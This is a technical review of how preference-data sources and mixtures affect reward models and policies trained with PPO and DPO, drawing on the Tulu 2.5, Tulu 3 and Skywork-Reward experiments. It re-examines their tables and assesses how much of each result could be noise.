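Best-of-16 results at 70B agree with the reasoning scores, at least for code. All four reward models chose from the same 16 responses to each prompt, so any difference in results came from how they scored them. With the mixture model, accuracy on the two coding tests fell from 37.2 to 35.4 and from 41.4 to 38.5. The score on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count, fell further, from 51.0 to 46.6. Noise in code pairs is unlikely to have caused that drop. At 13B, the mixture model improved IFEval from 47.1 to 50.3 and left both coding tests unchanged.

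The published best-of-16 average for the 70B mixture model, 60.6, looks wrong. Applying the method that Ivison and colleagues describe to the model's individual test results gives 59.6, and the same calculation reproduces the other three averages. If the individual results are right, the mixture lowered the 70B model's best-of-16 average by 1.5 points, not 0.5.

In the final test, Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train the 13B policy with each reward model, first on prompts from UltraFeedback and then on a mixed set that included more math and code.

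| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Coding, UltraFeedback prompts | Coding, mixed prompts | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
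| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

With UltraFeedback prompts, the average score was slightly lower with the mixture at both sizes, falling from 62.2 to 61.6 at 13B and from 62.8 to 61.8 at 70B. GSM8K scores also fell, from 53.0 to 51.0 at 13B and from 58.0 to 51.5 at 70B.

These differences are small compared with the likely noise. In an appendix about training speed, Ivison and colleagues report an average of 61.7 for what they describe as the same setup that scored 62.2 in their main comparison. That 0.5-point gap is almost as large as the 13B model's loss. The GSM8K scores all end in .0 or .5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, the 6.5-point fall at 70B amounts to 13 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

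The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than the size of any one of them. Across two model sizes and two sets of prompts, the mixture reward model gave the lower result in all four comparisons on each of GSM8K, coding and the overall average. The comparisons share reward models, so they aren't independent, but they make it unlikely that the mixture improved the policy and noise hid the gain.

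### Why the policies didn't improve

PPO used only UltraFeedback prompts in the main comparison, which gave an advantage to the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback. The mixture model had trained on the same 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs, but more than three quarters of its training data came from other sources. If it had strengths that the UltraFeedback prompts didn't test, PPO with broader prompts should have shown them.

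To test this idea, Ivison and colleagues gathered 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 code prompts, pooled them with UltraFeedback's, and sampled 60,908 to keep the amount of training the same. With the mixed prompts, average scores fell by 0.7 for the mixture reward models at both sizes, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the UltraFeedback reward models. Adding all the new prompts to all of UltraFeedback's didn't help either. For a policy built on Llama 3 8B and trained with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model, switching to mixed prompts cut the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

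Prompts did matter when they closely matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. With math prompts from elsewhere, the 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model struggled to improve GSM8K scores, and the 13B UltraFeedback model did worse than with UltraFeedback prompts. This fits the later finding by Malik and colleagues that PPO performs worse when its prompts differ from those used to train the reward model. The mixed prompts covered only math and code, though, so what the mixture models had learned about safety went unused.

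A large benchmark gain had the least room to help on safety, because the SFT model already scored 91.8 there. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model was barely better than guessing on RewardBench's Safety section, yet the policy trained with it also scored 91.8. Poor safety judgments evidently did no damage with these prompts, so a better reward model had little to fix. The 33.7-point gain could have mattered much more with an unsafe starting policy or with prompts that invite harmful answers.

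Another explanation is that the added sources were worse than UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on each source separately and ran PPO on that source's own prompts, the average score was 57.3 for StackExchange, 57.9 for HH-RLHF, 58.7 for Nectar and 62.2 for UltraFeedback. The mixture scored 61.6, well above the four-source mean of 59.0, so its reward model kept most of the benefit of the UltraFeedback data. However, the mixture's PPO run used UltraFeedback prompts, which favors it in this comparison. On this account, diluting the best source lowered the score slightly, and the other sources added no benefit that the tests could detect. A run with UltraFeedback at 60% or 80% of the mixture would have shown whether dilution was responsible, but all the mixture results use the same mixing proportions.

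RewardBench may also be a poor test of how well a reward model will work in PPO. According to *RM-Bench* (2024), which presents a rival benchmark, RewardBench typically pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's. A reward model can often choose correctly by recognizing the stronger model. During PPO, it has to compare responses from a single policy, which differ much less. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of only 0.21 between RewardBench scores and policy performance (p = 0.51). These figures imply only about a dozen data points, too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship. *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds that RewardBench's makers acknowledged possible spurious correlations in its reasoning sections and hadn't studied how its scores relate to downstream results.

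The 13B UltraFeedback reward model also has a bias that would affect its benchmark score more than a policy trained with it. *RM-Bench* found that on coding tasks the model strongly prefers responses that contain only code, which would lower its accuracy wherever the better response includes an explanation. The coding tests for the policies run the code and ignore the rest, so a policy that learned to leave out explanations would not score lower.

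The KL penalty may also have been too weak for the 70B mixture model. Ivison and colleagues set its coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones after pilot experiments on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and they show the effect of varying it only for the two UltraFeedback models. Reducing $\beta$ raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, and lowered scores on GSM8K. Switching from the 70B UltraFeedback model to the 70B mixture model had the same effect without any change in $\beta$: the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.7 to 31.6 and its GSM8K score fell by 6.5 points. This may be because the mixture model's scores were more spread out, so the penalty restrained the policy less. Ivison and colleagues didn't normalize the rewards, although they found PPO fairly robust to differences in scale. If the penalty was too weak, some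 of the loss at 70B came from a setting that a developer could correct rather than from the data.

### Tulu 3's search through combinations of sources

By Tulu 3, AllenAI had stopped collecting ready-made preference datasets and was generating most of its own. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took prompts from many sources and collected four responses to each from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one.

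The Tulu 3 search is a cleaner test of prompt sources than the Tulu 2.5 comparison because most of its sources share a labeller and a method of generating responses, so they differ mainly in their prompts. The Tulu 2.5 sources differed in labeller, response quality and topic all at once.

The search is seriously limited as a guide to designing reward models because Lambert and colleagues used DPO throughout. They chose DPO, in a version that divides each response's log-probability by its length, because it is simpler and faster than PPO. They compared the two methods on one mixture from partway through development, and for that they trained the reward model once and didn't tune it. They report no comparison of reward models trained on different mixtures, so any conclusion drawn from the search about reward model mixtures is an inference from DPO results.

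All the mixtures in the next table include prompts the team had already used in supervised fine-tuning. To make the "IF-augmented" pairs, the team added constraints such as a word limit to older prompts. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and "WildChat IF" is the subset whose prompts already contain constraints. WildChat prompts are labeled "reused" if they had appeared in supervised fine-tuning and "unused" otherwise. Persona IF is a set of instruction-following pairs described below.

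| Sources added to the reused fine-tuning prompts | Average |
|---|---|
| IF-augmented, WildChat IF, UltraFeedback prompts, reused WildChat | 62.27 |
| The same four, plus Persona IF | 61.99 |
| IF-augmented, WildChat IF, UltraFeedback prompts | 61.83 |
| IF-augmented, WildChat IF, unused WildChat | 61.76 |
| IF-augmented, WildChat IF | 61.59 |
| IF-augmented, WildChat IF, UltraFeedback prompts, reused WildChat, unused WildChat | 61.55 |
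| IF-augmented, WildChat IF, UltraFeedback prompts, reused WildChat | 61.25 |
| IF-augmented | 60.87 |
| Unused WildChat | 60.86 |
| Persona IF | 60.84 |

Lambert and colleagues list 14 combinations of sources, which they describe as only some of their experiments, with average scores from 60.54 to 62.27. They varied which sources to include but did not adjust their weights, so each source's share was proportional to its size. Of the 271,409 pairs in the final 8B mixture, 43% come from reused fine-tuning prompts, 35% from the three sets aimed at instruction following, 15% from UltraFeedback prompts and 6% from reused WildChat prompts.

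Adding the unused WildChat prompts to the best mixture lowered the average score from 62.27 to 61.55, and the team left them out of the 8B mixture. But in a separate test with 100,000 prompts from a range of datasets, unused prompts did slightly better than reused ones. The final 70B mixture also includes all 82,783 unused WildChat pairs, a quarter of its data. Either the value of this source depends on model size and the rest of the mixture, or the 0.72-point loss at 8B was noise.

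### Two identical rows with different results

The first and seventh rows of the table list the same sources, but their averages are 62.27 and 61.25. Lambert and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have repeated the run with another random seed, or changed something the table doesn't show, such as the learning rate, starting model or dataset version. The published table may also have a misplaced tick.

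The conclusions about individual sources depend on which of the two rows is the baseline:

| Change to the mixture | Effect with 62.27 as baseline | Effect with 61.25 as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Add unused WildChat | −0.72 | +0.30 |
| Add Persona IF | −0.28 | +0.74 |
| Remove reused WildChat | −0.44 | +0.58 |

Every effect changes sign, so these runs can't establish whether any of the three sources helps or hurts the average.

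If the 1.02-point gap between the two rows is random, the implied standard deviation of a single run is about 0.7 points. Fourteen equally good mixtures would then have an expected range of about 2.5 points, more than the 1.73 observed, so the entire ranking could be noise. However, an estimate from one pair of runs is very rough, and other evidence suggests less noise. When the team repeated supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model with five seeds, the averages ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. DPO could be more sensitive to the seed, but a 1.02-point gap from the seed alone would be surprising. At 8B, an undisclosed difference between the runs looks more likely, and it would make comparisons across the table just as unreliable. At 70B, three fine-tuning seeds gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so a developer can learn very little from a difference of one or two points between single runs at that size.

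In a small experiment at 70B, the learning rate determined which of two mixtures scored higher. Lambert and colleagues compared their final 70B mixture with an earlier one made of Persona IF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and reused fine-tuning prompts. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the earlier mixture scored 72.74 and the final one 71.14. At $2\times10^{-7}$, the final mixture scored higher, with 74.35 against 71.17.

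Broader patterns in the search are more credible than the effect of any one source. In the table, the three combinations with a single added source all score below 60.9, and every combination with at least two added sources scores above 61.2. The larger mixtures also contain more pairs, so their higher scores may reflect quantity as well as variety. But adding more pairs for the same prompts didn't help. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing its responses in new ways left the average about the same and slightly lowered GSM8K and AlpacaEval scores. Adding more unique prompts did improve results, which supports counting a source's prompts as well as its pairs.

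### Why Persona IF stayed in the 8B mixture

Lambert and colleagues' final 8B mixture matches the second row, which averages 61.99. They chose it over the mixture with the highest average because they also wanted to improve precise instruction following, which IFEval measures. Persona IF contains 19,890 pairs made for this purpose. Each pair began as a prompt with constraints and a response that met them. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint. The rejected response answers the rewritten prompt and no longer satisfies the original. The two responses can be similar in most other respects, so the pair isolates the skill of following constraints.

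Adding Persona IF improved IFEval substantially and lowered the average only slightly. When the team added it to only the reused fine-tuning prompts, the average also rose. Similar sets for math and code didn't improve scores on the tests they targeted, so the team left them out.

A second attempt to target instruction following did less well. The team generated more than 66,000 further IF-augmented pairs and used programs to check whether each preferred response met its constraints, which left about 26,000. These verified pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average. Combining them with Persona IF gave the best IFEval result but a lower average, so the final mixture uses the unverified IF-augmented pairs. Correct labels alone evidently didn't make the pairs more useful. Persona IF's rejected responses fail a constraint by design, but filtering only the preferred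 responses can leave pairs in which both responses meet the constraint, and those pairs carry no information about it.

The team's decision to keep Persona IF at 8B depended as much on its priorities as on the evidence, because it cared more about IFEval than an unweighted average of the tests would reflect. A developer who chose weights by that average alone would have rejected the source for a loss of 0.28 points, which is smaller than the unexplained gap between the two identical rows. At 70B, the team left Persona IF out, and IFEval rose by only 0.5 points between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, from 82.1 to 82.6, compared with a rise from 72.8 to 81.1 at 8B. The missing pairs are only one possible reason, since the 70B model started much higher.

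### How far the DPO results carry over

A later paper, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), compares five DPO datasets on 14 tests, using Llama and Qwen models. The Tulu 3 mixture had the best average for both model families. A specialized set of code pairs helped mainly on code and did worse than Tulu 3 on math, reasoning and instruction following. The comparison confirms that the mixture is a strong general choice for DPO, but it doesn't test the individual decisions behind it.

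The main evidence that these results apply to reward models comes from Tulu 2.5, where five datasets ranked in the same order by average score under DPO and PPO. Those averages were up to 6 points apart, while the Tulu 3 combinations differ by less than 2, so they are much less certain to keep their order. DPO also changes how likely the model is to write the responses it trains on. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO worked better when some of those responses came from the model being trained. Such pairs could also help a reward model, since it will later have to score that model's responses, but it doesn't learn to write them.

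Malik and colleagues got a gain from combining the Tulu 3 and Skywork data, which is more direct evidence and supports including the Tulu 3 mixture in a larger pool. Testing the mixture's internal proportions would require training a reward model on each of several Tulu 3 combinations, with repeated seeds, and comparing them on a fixed benchmark before running PPO with the best few.

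## What open reward model reports show about individual sources

The Tulu 3 team judged sources by the policies that DPO produced from them. In three other sets of experiments, researchers trained reward models on different data and scored those models directly. Skywork AI, a company that releases open reward models, ran two of these sets, and AllenAI ran the third.

### How Skywork cut 378,000 pairs to 80,000

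Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started from seven public datasets with about 378,000 pairs in total. Four of them belong to the Magpie series, in which a language model writes both the prompts and the responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scores five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the pair. Magpie supplied about 93% of the pool, and the researchers worried that it would drown out the rest. They cut the pool to 81,973 pairs:

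| Source | Pairs kept | Share | Who labeled the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1 70B) | 29,682 | 36.2% | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra (Llama 3.1 405B) | 27,785 | 33.9% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Humans |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Humans |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3 70B) | 2,030 | 2.5% | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air (Llama 3 8B) | 42 | 0.1% | ArmoRM |

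Skywork-Reward did not set explicit mixture weights, but its selection rules had the same effect. It ranked Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two responses, then kept the top 30% of math pairs, the top 30% of code pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Judging by those rates, selection raised math from about 29% of Magpie to 50%, and code from 8% to 14%.

ArmoRM often rated responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter models, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. To correct this, they subtracted 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 Pro set. Each set began with about 98,000 pairs. Magpie Air ended with 42 and the Llama 3 Pro set with 2,030. Liu and colleagues chose the offsets by hand without searching for the best values, and the offsets removed nearly all of two sets that had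 made up half of the original pool.

WildGuardMix contains harmful prompts, for which a refusal is preferred, and harmless ones, for which an answer is preferred. An early reward model already ranked the ordinary pairs well, so Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial ones. Adding all of these hurt general performance more than it improved safety on their internal tests. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere. Correctly ranked pairs start with a smaller gradient than misranked ones, so this filter reduced the source's effective weight as well as its size.

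To test the result, they trained two base models on the selected set, on the full pool and on Preference 700K, an older public mixture that includes HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and five other sources. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Base model | Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference 700K | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
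| Llama 3.1 8B | Full pool, 378K | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected, 80K | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Preference 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Full pool, 378K | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Selected, 80K | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of sources. Replacing Preference 700K with the full pool raised the headline score by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one, while selection added only 0.7 and 1.2. Nearly all of the first gain came from Chat Hard, where scores rose by 17.2 and 15.8 points. OffsetBias may be the reason, because its rejected responses look well-formed but contain specific errors, and Chat Hard tests models on similar responses. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model without OffsetBias, so this is a guess.

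Selection raised math and code from about a third of the data to nearly half, but Reasoning scores fell slightly for both models. They were already above 96, so they had little room to rise. The selected set also did better with far less training, since two passes over it cover about 164,000 pairs, compared with 756,000 for the full pool. Without a run on 80,000 random pairs, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better pairs, from different proportions or from the shorter run.

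The researchers later filtered the selected set down to 66,000 pairs, which raised the headline scores to 94.9 and 96.3. Adding 20,000 pairs they had previously discarded from Magpie raised the scores again, to 95.5 and 96.8. They did not release these models because they couldn't tell whether the gains reflected better judgment or overfitting to RewardBench.

Liu and colleagues had another reason for caution, because RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might overlap with the benchmark. Removing those pairs raised the headline scores by 0.6 and 0.5 points, although one would expect a drop if the model had benefited from seeing the test prompts. They suggest that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Preference 700K had more overlap, with 15,349 matching prompts, and still scored lower.

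### Skywork and Tulu data, separately and together

Malik and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training 120 reward models with different base models, learning rates, numbers of epochs and training data. The data were the 80,000 Skywork pairs, the 270,000 pairs of the Tulu 3 8B mixture, or both in full. Each row below shows the best run on RewardBench 2 for one combination of base model and data. In this benchmark, Focus tests whether a response answers the question asked, IF tests precise instruction following, and Ties tests whether a model treats equally correct answers alike.

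| Base model | Data | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Math | IF | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | Tulu | 72.6 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 | 33.1 | 49.1 | 62.0 |
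| Tulu 8B DPO | Skywork | 63.2 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 57.9 | 39.4 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | Both | 75.2 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu | 72.4 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 62.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork | 60.2 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 59.0 | 65.2 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 76.4 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
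| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 31.9 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
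| Tulu 70B SFT | Tulu | 79.6 | 83.1 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 32.5 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Tulu 70B SFT | Both | 80.8 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 36.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 81.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

Tulu and Skywork data have different strengths. Across the five smaller base models, Tulu data gave an average Factuality score of 72.8, compared with 61.9 for Skywork data. Skywork data gave higher averages on Safety (88.7 to 81.9) and Focus (89.0 to 73.7). All three differences went the same way for every base model.

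Combining the sources preserved most of their individual strengths. The combined data averaged 74.8 on Factuality, higher than either source alone, and 86.3 on both Safety and Focus. Skywork supplied only about 23% of the combined pairs, but the mixture kept roughly two thirds of Skywork's advantage on Safety and four fifths of its advantage on Focus. A source's effect on a domain evidently isn't proportional to its share of the pairs, and a modest share may be enough when a skill is learned mainly from one source.

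Combining the two sources raised the average score for every base model, by between 1.5 and 8.8 points over the better single source. The largest gain, for Qwen, is due in large part to a jump on Ties, which has only 102 prompts, but the combination still scores higher for all five base models when that domain is excluded. The combination's larger size could explain part of the gain. Malik and colleagues report that shrinking either source hurt performance, and they didn't test a combination cut to the size of a single source.

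The average math score, by contrast, barely changed with the choice of data. It was 63.2 with Tulu data, 63.0 with Skywork and 63.1 with both, although the Magpie math pairs alone make up 36% of the Skywork set. The base model mattered more. Qwen reached 71.6 with Skywork or combined data, higher than either 70-billion-parameter model. With 183 math prompts, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so most of the differences between data choices on one base model could be noise. The averages may be so close because ArmoRM labeled the Magpie pairs by overall score, without checking the answers.

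Small differences between the best runs call for some caution because Malik and colleagues selected those runs by their scores on the benchmark itself. They also did most of their early tuning on Tulu 8B SFT, which gave that model more chances to score well. Tuning mattered more than the choice of data. With Tulu data on that base, average scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and number of epochs.

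The ranking of the two sources also reversed after PPO on Tulu prompts. Policies trained with Skywork-only reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5, while those trained with the better Tulu-only reward models built on the same base scored 59.5 to 60.7.

### One reward model per public dataset

In an appendix to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and scored it on seven benchmarks. Besides the two versions of RewardBench and RM-Bench, these include PPE Preference, built from human votes on Chatbot Arena. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench test whether a model can pick the correct answer, and RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world task. A selection of the results:

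| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture | 84.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 69.4 |
| All datasets pooled | 79.5 | 70.2 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B mixture | 82.1 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 72.4 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 68.7 |
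| Preference 700K | 85.6 | 72.1 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.9 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 2.5 data | 76.7 | 71.4 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 60.6 | 67.1 |
| AceCodePair-300K | 80.6 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 63.6 |
| UltraInteract | 81.3 | 69.8 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 61.4 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 80.2 | 70.4 | 55.1 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
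| Arena 100k | 74.5 | 58.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 78.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 63.9 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| OffsetBias | 68.5 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Magpie Ultra | 68.1 | 58.6 | 40.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless and red-team parts | 51.3 | 56.3 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

The top 12 datasets lie within 1.3 points of each other, too close for their ranking to be informative. Seven of them are mixtures from AllenAI's Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 projects. UltraFeedback alone matches the much larger Tulu 3 mixture. The Tulu 2.5 data average only 1.6 points less than the Tulu 3 mixture. They trail it by 9.1 points on RewardBench 2 but lead on PPE Preference and JudgeBench.

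A dataset's average score can hide large differences between benchmarks. Arena 100k has the highest PPE Preference score of any dataset, 69.4, but only 52.2 on RewardBench 2. Its pairs come from the same website as the PPE Preference test, so a reward model trained on them learns the preferences of that site's users, which don't transfer to tests of factuality or precise instruction following. UltraInteract, a set of reasoning pairs, ranks 25th by average but first on PPE Correctness.

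The table doesn't show how useful Code-Preference-Pairs is for code, because several of the benchmarks include coding questions but none of the seven columns reports them separately. We would expect a narrow source to have a low average when most of the tests concern other things. AceCodePair-300K, also a code set, did better overall and slightly beat UltraFeedback on RM-Bench.

In the earlier comparison, the original 80,000-pair Skywork set beat Preference 700K by 5.6 points on RewardBench with the 8B model, but most of that advantage seems to have been specific to RewardBench. On the other six benchmarks, the Preference 700K model in this table averages 65.9, while the two 8B models that Liu and colleagues released average 66.4 with the original data and 65.1 without the overlapping prompts. The match isn't exact, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't name the base model behind its single-dataset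 runs.

### What a source's own score can predict

Let $S(M)$ be the score of a reward model trained on mixture $M$. Training on source $s$ alone measures $S(\{s\})$, but a developer deciding whether to add the source needs to know

$$S(M \cup \{s\}) - S(M)$$

How well a source performs alone can be very different from how much it adds to a mixture. Magpie Ultra and OffsetBias are among the five worst datasets in the table, but together they make up 44% of the selected Skywork set. The best of that set's seven sources averages 67.0 when used alone, while the Llama model trained on the full selection averages 70.1 on the same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues kept only Magpie Ultra's highest-scoring pairs, which helps explain the difference for that dataset. OffsetBias corrects biases that other sources introduce, so it has nothing to correct when used alone.

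Another pair of datasets comes close to a direct test. RLHFlow, a group that publishes open preference data, released two versions of a collection, apparently one with safety pairs and one without. The version with safety pairs averages 68.9 and the other 66.2. The gap is largest on RM-Bench, at 73.5 against 64.4. The names are the only evidence of how the versions differ, and other changes may have contributed. The safety-only sources in the table do poorly by themselves, though, and the harmless and red-team parts of HH-RLHF come last by more than ten points.

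High scores can also mislead because two good sources may contain much of the same information. The Tulu 3 mixture already contains UltraFeedback prompts, so adding UltraFeedback to it would probably help less than their nearly equal scores suggest. Malik and colleagues raised the average RewardBench 2 score by several points by combining two sources with different strengths. But when the Skywork team pooled all the datasets, the average across seven benchmarks was half a point lower than with the best single dataset. Overlap, conflicting labels and poor data could all have contributed.

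The table also compares datasets of about 10,000 pairs with others of several hundred thousand. Each model was trained for one epoch, so a small source may score poorly because its model had too little training. In a mixture, the model can learn the general task of ranking responses from other sources and needs the small source only for its specialty.

Single-source runs are more useful for finding sources with particular strengths or problems than for setting weights. A source that leads on one benchmark deserves a trial in the mixture even if its average is low. A source that does worse than guessing needs a closer look. The HH-RLHF model agreed with human votes on PPE Preference only 41.9% of the time, perhaps because it learned to prefer refusals. The source may still be useful for harmful prompts, but this result suggests keeping its weight low or limiting it to prompts where a refusal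 is appropriate.

### How Skywork built its 26-million-pair mixture

For the main models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They decided whether to keep each pair and which way to label it, without giving any source a fixed weight.

The first stage started from the decontaminated Skywork set and ran for eight rounds. Annotators checked some of the pairs by hand, using search engines and language models for help, and the team set these "gold" pairs aside as a test. In each round, they trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and looked for gold pairs that it got wrong or was unsure about. They then searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct response, the number of pairs retrieved is

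$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer therefore brings in eight similar pairs, a correct answer at $p = 0.6$ brings in four, and one at $p = 0.95$ brings in one. This reweights the data toward pairs like those the model gets wrong or is less confident about. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

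In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. They trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. A pair could pass directly if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. The full process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

The task mix was very different from that of the earlier set. Language models classified 40.4% of the prompts in the collection as information seeking, 32.7% as coding and only 7.5% as math. The resulting 8B Llama model still scored 77.6 on the math section of RewardBench 2, compared with 62.8 for its predecessor. Although math's share was smaller than in the earlier set, it amounted to about two million pairs, far more than the earlier set contained.

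The ablations test the curation rather than the sources. Using an early version with 16 million pairs, the team trained reward models on the data accumulated after each round of the first stage:

| Data | Seed set | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
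| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

More uncurated data barely helped, and adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage left the model no better than one trained on the seed set. With the full curation process, an 8B model trained on about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the early mixture) beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70B parameters.

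With human guidance, reversing the labels of rejected pairs and returning them to the training data added four points by the last round, but without that guidance it made almost no difference. In a separate check, people agreed with 92% of the flips made by the team's two reward models, but with only 60% of those made by two earlier Skywork models. Many pairs in public datasets therefore seem to have useful responses and the wrong label. Lowering a source's weight would reduce the harm from such pairs but also waste the information in them.

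Human curation contributed most in the first-round ablations, improving the average by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. The gain depended on what information and tools annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, it was 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference the team had already measured between the subsets used in that test. Notes on what a good response should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, annotators would have checked roughly 100,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each.

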